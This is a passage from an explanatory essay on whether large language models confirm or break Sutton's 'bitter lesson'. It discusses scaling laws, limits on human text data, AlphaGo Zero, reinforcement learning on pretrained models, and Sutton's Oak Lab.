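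When asked there whether language models are consistent with his essay, Sutton said they are "both a positive example and a negative example of the bitter lesson". They are a positive example because they "drink in the internet", which made enormous scaling possible. They may become a negative one because the internet is finite and the world is far bigger than everything stored on it. Sutton said only that "it could be" a case of relying too much on human knowledge and eventually being held back.

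His interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked about getting round the shortage with synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates. She suggested that this was a general method that uses computation. "That's just a big mistake," Sutton said. He argued that any program that generates such data describes a small, simplified world and will be wrong about the real one in ways that matter. For example, it cannot capture what another person is thinking, or how friction will wear down a particular robot's motors.

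Javed instead objected that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. If a company wanted a drone to navigate by echoes like a bat, experts would first have to work out what data to generate. Huang replied that a model's falling error could show which dataset was better, and that companies had successfully trained self-driving cars largely in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build those simulators and correct them whenever they failed to match real roads. He was open to simulation, but he wanted agents to build their own simulators from experience and repair them as they went.

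The founders of Oak Lab sounded more willing to begin with pretraining on human data than Sutton had been with Patel. Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the big disagreement was about not letting the model learn afterwards. He accepted that the code editor Cursor already updates one of its models from users' behaviour, though only in large batches collected from many people, so it cannot teach one person's copy something specific. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that he only appears to favour learning because everyone else is talking about knowledge. Javed thought, however, that their own algorithms would require training a new model from scratch.

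Sutton has also praised language models as "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the skilful use of language by neural networks, one he had not expected. He is frustrated that people treat this success as the whole of AI, since he puts language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He expects language models to have "a good run", but thinks they might be at risk if his own project works.

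## Do language models follow the lesson or break it?

Sutton considers language models a positive example of the bitter lesson because of their training method and a negative one because of their training data.

### The case for

In pretraining, the network guesses the next token, compares the guess with the token a person wrote, and shifts its weights slightly to make that token more likely. The procedure is the same for French verbs, organic chemistry and Python code, and nobody supplies a grammar or a dictionary. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the results improve steadily with computation. Language models have also displaced the kind of system Sutton warned against, such as translation programs whose rules linguists wrote by hand. He told Sequoia Capital that language was "always a holdout for symbolic methods" until LLMs changed how people thought about it. His 2019 essay had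 said that statistics already dominated the field, so he was now crediting LLMs with a bigger victory than the essay described.

If this is right, an LLM is a general method that scales with computation and beats hand-built knowledge. One objection is that LLMs are less general than they look. Karpathy points out that people wrote the pretraining text, curate the fine-tuning examples, and tune the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning. But the vision networks that Sutton praised also kept some human design, and he judged them against the systems they replaced. Karpathy similarly calls LLMs "practically" bitter-lesson-pilled compared with much of what came before, though he thinks they fall short of the ideal.

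### The case against

The opposing argument is that language models break the lesson because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. They therefore contain mostly what people have already discovered, whereas Sutton wanted agents that discover things for themselves. The supply of that text is also finite while computation keeps growing, so at some point models will have too little new text to benefit from extra computation.

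Patel (2025) restated Sutton's position in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a week after their conversation. Patel added that the lesson favours techniques that make good use of computation, but most of an LLM's computation goes into running it for users, and it learns nothing while it runs. Even in reinforcement learning, Patel said, LLMs practise in environments that people built to teach them particular skills.

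The claim about human data conflicts with Sutton's own examples. Speech recognisers learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and vision networks learned from photographs that people had labelled. Yet Sutton wrote that deep learning methods in speech "rely even less on human knowledge", and mentioned their huge training sets in the same sentence. That makes sense only if "human knowledge" means knowledge that researchers build into the design. By that standard, a network that learns grammar from books doesn't break the lesson any more than one that learns phonemes from transcribed speech.

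Language models, however, draw on human solutions more than image classifiers do. A photograph may be labelled "dog", but the network still has to learn how to recognise one. Text contains explanations, proofs and finished programs, so a language model can absorb solutions that people have already worked out. The essay's closing call for agents that discover things is therefore a more serious challenge to LLMs than to image classifiers.

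In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Anna Rogers (2026) agrees that Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build the systems. She thinks this leaves a "giant loophole" for all the human work in the training data. In her view, the essay's opening examples, chess and Go, misled readers. A game program can generate unlimited positions and select which to practise, and the information it gets is uniform in quality. But a person has to write a text, and its quality depends on their reasons for writing it.

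Rogers argues that scaling made language systems more dependent on human work. Developers now compare candidate sets of pretraining text and keep the ones that raise scores on chosen benchmarks. In her view, researchers once wrote hundreds of patterns by hand and now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern. Any large sample of text will cover the common patterns but always miss some rare ones, and researchers cannot tell which. She concludes that when a system has to model human knowledge itself, progress will always need better knowledge as well as better methods, and that the field should reward the people who supply that knowledge.

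Rogers is right that the total amount of human work inside these systems has grown enormously, but researchers themselves now need to know less about each subject. A team building a rule-based translator had to include people who understood both languages, while an LLM learns to translate from text that people mostly wrote for other reasons. The 2019 essay considers only the researchers' share of the work, and by that measure LLMs fit its lesson well. Rogers objects to leaving out everyone else's share.

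### How much does the shortage of text matter?

A formula from 2022 gives a rough idea of how much a limited supply of text would hold language models back. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is again the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

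Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use. Their range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. With D fixed at 300 trillion, the data penalty is 410.7/(3 × 10^14)^0.28, or about 0.036, however large the model becomes. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the formula gives:

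| Weights | Training operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10^27 | 1.760 |
| 10 trillion | 2 × 10^28 | 1.742 |
| 100 trillion | 2 × 10^29 | 1.733 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.726 |

Multiplying the computation by 100 lowers the loss by less than 0.03, and no amount of computation takes it below 1.726. That supports the claim that extra computation eventually stops improving models pretrained on human text. But the shortage of text adds only 0.036 to the loss, which means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 3.5 per cent lower, on average, than it would with unlimited text. Nearly all the remaining loss is E, which more text of the same kind would not reduce. A model that reached E would imitate human writing perfectly, and Sutton would still object to it, because he objects to imitation as the goal. His argument therefore depends less on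 text running out than he sometimes suggests.

These figures are historical and very approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models that had seen at most 500 billion tokens, so the table extends it 600-fold. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the data in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) and got different constants, which would reduce the data penalty to about 0.01. Small differences in loss can also substantially affect what a model can do.

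Developers have since also trained models on text that models generate and programs or other models filter, and on a model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. In OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Andrew Trask suggests private data as another source. He puts the training sets of leading models at 100 to 200 terabytes and the world's digitised data at about 180 zettabytes, roughly a billion times more. Much of that data is not text. OpenMined also has a stake in the argument, because it exists to make private data usable. More hospital records and company files would postpone the shortage, but they would still be human data.

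### What happened in Go

Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, and DeepMind's Go programs offer a precedent. Early versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in thousands of human games, then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules. In each position it ran a search, guided by its neural network, to find a better move than the network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

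*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reported that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score exaggerates the effect of dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points to AlphaGo's Elo rating. A 200-point lead in Elo means winning about three games in four.

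AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89–11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict human experts' moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting those moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Sutton likewise expects human data to give language models a head start, and systems that learn from experience to overtake them later.

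Go also supports the other side. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games had not kept it at a human level. A program can use the rules of Go to work out exactly what follows from each move and who has won, so it can produce perfect training data for as long as the computers run. Karpathy calls the game "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe" and finds it hard to see an equivalent in the messy real world.

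### Starting from what people know

Sutton's other example of learning without human data is animals. Karpathy doubts that they start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and he does not believe it could learn that from scratch by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learner does at first. He thinks evolution has already set up its brain through its DNA. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on data from the internet. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give billions of weights a useful starting point before reinforcement learning.

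Trask tries to quantify the computation this saves. He estimates that relearning everything evolution has learned could take more than 10^50 operations, counting the neural activity of every organism that contributed. A current AI model takes about 10^26, which is smaller by a factor of 10^24. Closing that gap would take about 120 years if computation doubled every 18 months, the rate Sutton assumed in his interview with Sequoia Capital.

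The estimate is a poor guide to what Sutton's approach would require, because he wants researchers to design the learning algorithm rather than repeat evolution. A good algorithm could need far less experience than natural selection did. AlphaGo Zero learned in days much of what people had discovered about Go over thousands of years. Still, Trask's figure suggests that learning "from scratch" can take enormous resources. Sutton also does not expect every future machine to start from scratch. He said in the same interview that people would copy an experienced robot and let the copy go on learning.

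Patel thinks imitation and reinforcement learning are closer than Sutton allows. He says predicting a token is like a very short game in which the reward depends on how good the prediction was. He accepts that this teaches a model what a person would say, but he cares more about whether it then helps the model learn from real results. He borrows an analogy from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but civilisation could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels.

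This argument is strong because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. In a typical method for LLMs, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and there is nothing to reinforce. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts will get at least one success in 16 tries on 56 per cent of problems, but a model that succeeds on 0.1 per cent will do so on under 2 per cent. A network with random weights, which produces gibberish, would almost never get a useful signal. Patel says that nobody yet knows how to train a model from scratch this way to solve olympiad problems or build whole applications.

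Patel does not think the present method is final. A right-or-wrong result at the end of an attempt gives the model about one bit of information, even if the attempt took tens of thousands of tokens, and people learn far more than that from an experience. He expects LLMs to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision. That is compatible with the bitter lesson, since Sutton's claim is about the long run.

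### Reinforcement learning on top of a language model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how well a pretrained model could learn to reason without worked examples. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, attempted problems and received reward for correct answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The standard DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from worked examples, scored 79.8 per cent, a difference of about half a question on a 30-question test.

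In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a model with a trillion weights. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, it scored 84.2 per cent on AIME 2026, while a version about a tenth of the size scored 65.3. They then collected the large model's shortest correct solutions, had it cut redundant steps, and retrained the original model on the result, which raised the score to 88.1. A second round of reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5. During training, the model began to check its own work and explore several approaches in parallel without being shown how. Tang and colleagues regard this as confirmation of the bitter lesson, because computation and scale made hand-crafted reasoning techniques unnecessary.

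That reading fits what happened after pretraining. But the "zero" in these names means something different than it does in AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights, because R1-Zero and Ring-Zero began with models already trained on an enormous amount of human text. Ring-Zero's rewards also depended on reference answers. Tang and colleagues write that a model's ability to explore is "strictly bounded by its internal world model", and that larger models do better because they start with more knowledge. So scale helped partly by letting the model retain more of what people had written. The experiments show that LLMs can improve their reasoning without human demonstrations, but they leave open whether a system could do without the human text.

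Other LLM-based systems did better still. Tang and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 98.3 per cent on AIME 2026. Rogers distrusts the benchmark scores that companies report for closed systems, partly because OpenAI had privileged access to the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Even accurate scores on a test with known answers measure problem-solving rather than the discovery of anything new. Sutton had already accepted in his June speech that LLM-based systems can make discoveries when something outside the model tests their ideas.

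Patel noted in 2025 that reinforcement learning had already taught pretrained models to write whole working applications. These results show no sign yet of the pattern Sutton described in 2019, in which an approach based on human knowledge levels off and an opposing one overtakes it. But LLM-based systems now learn partly from their own attempts, so their progress can no longer be credited to imitation alone.

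### The state of the alternative

OaK still has no large-scale demonstration because it depends on reliable continual learning. According to The Tech, Sutton said at MIT that the field has needed this for 40 years. When a conventional network keeps training, new learning can overwrite what it learned before, or it can gradually lose its ability to learn.

Sutton and Javed have partial remedies. One gives every weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so most weights barely move when a new example arrives. Another, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights to the network, and ordinary training then determines which are useful. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he hoped to combine such ideas into a much better form of continual learning "in the next couple years".

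OaK also has to learn a model of the world and plan with it. Sutton told his interviewers that the field had no examples of this, though he suspected that someone would find an odd exception. DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2020, is a prominent exception. It learned to predict what it needed for planning and mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. Javed's narrower version of the claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

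BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (July 2026) described Oak Lab as "still in its earliest stages". Javed expects the new algorithms to perform worse than current ones before they perform better, and he thinks the big AI companies are too committed to their products to accept that. If he is right, poor early results would be weak evidence of whether the approach will eventually work, so Sutton's forecast would be hard to test for some years.
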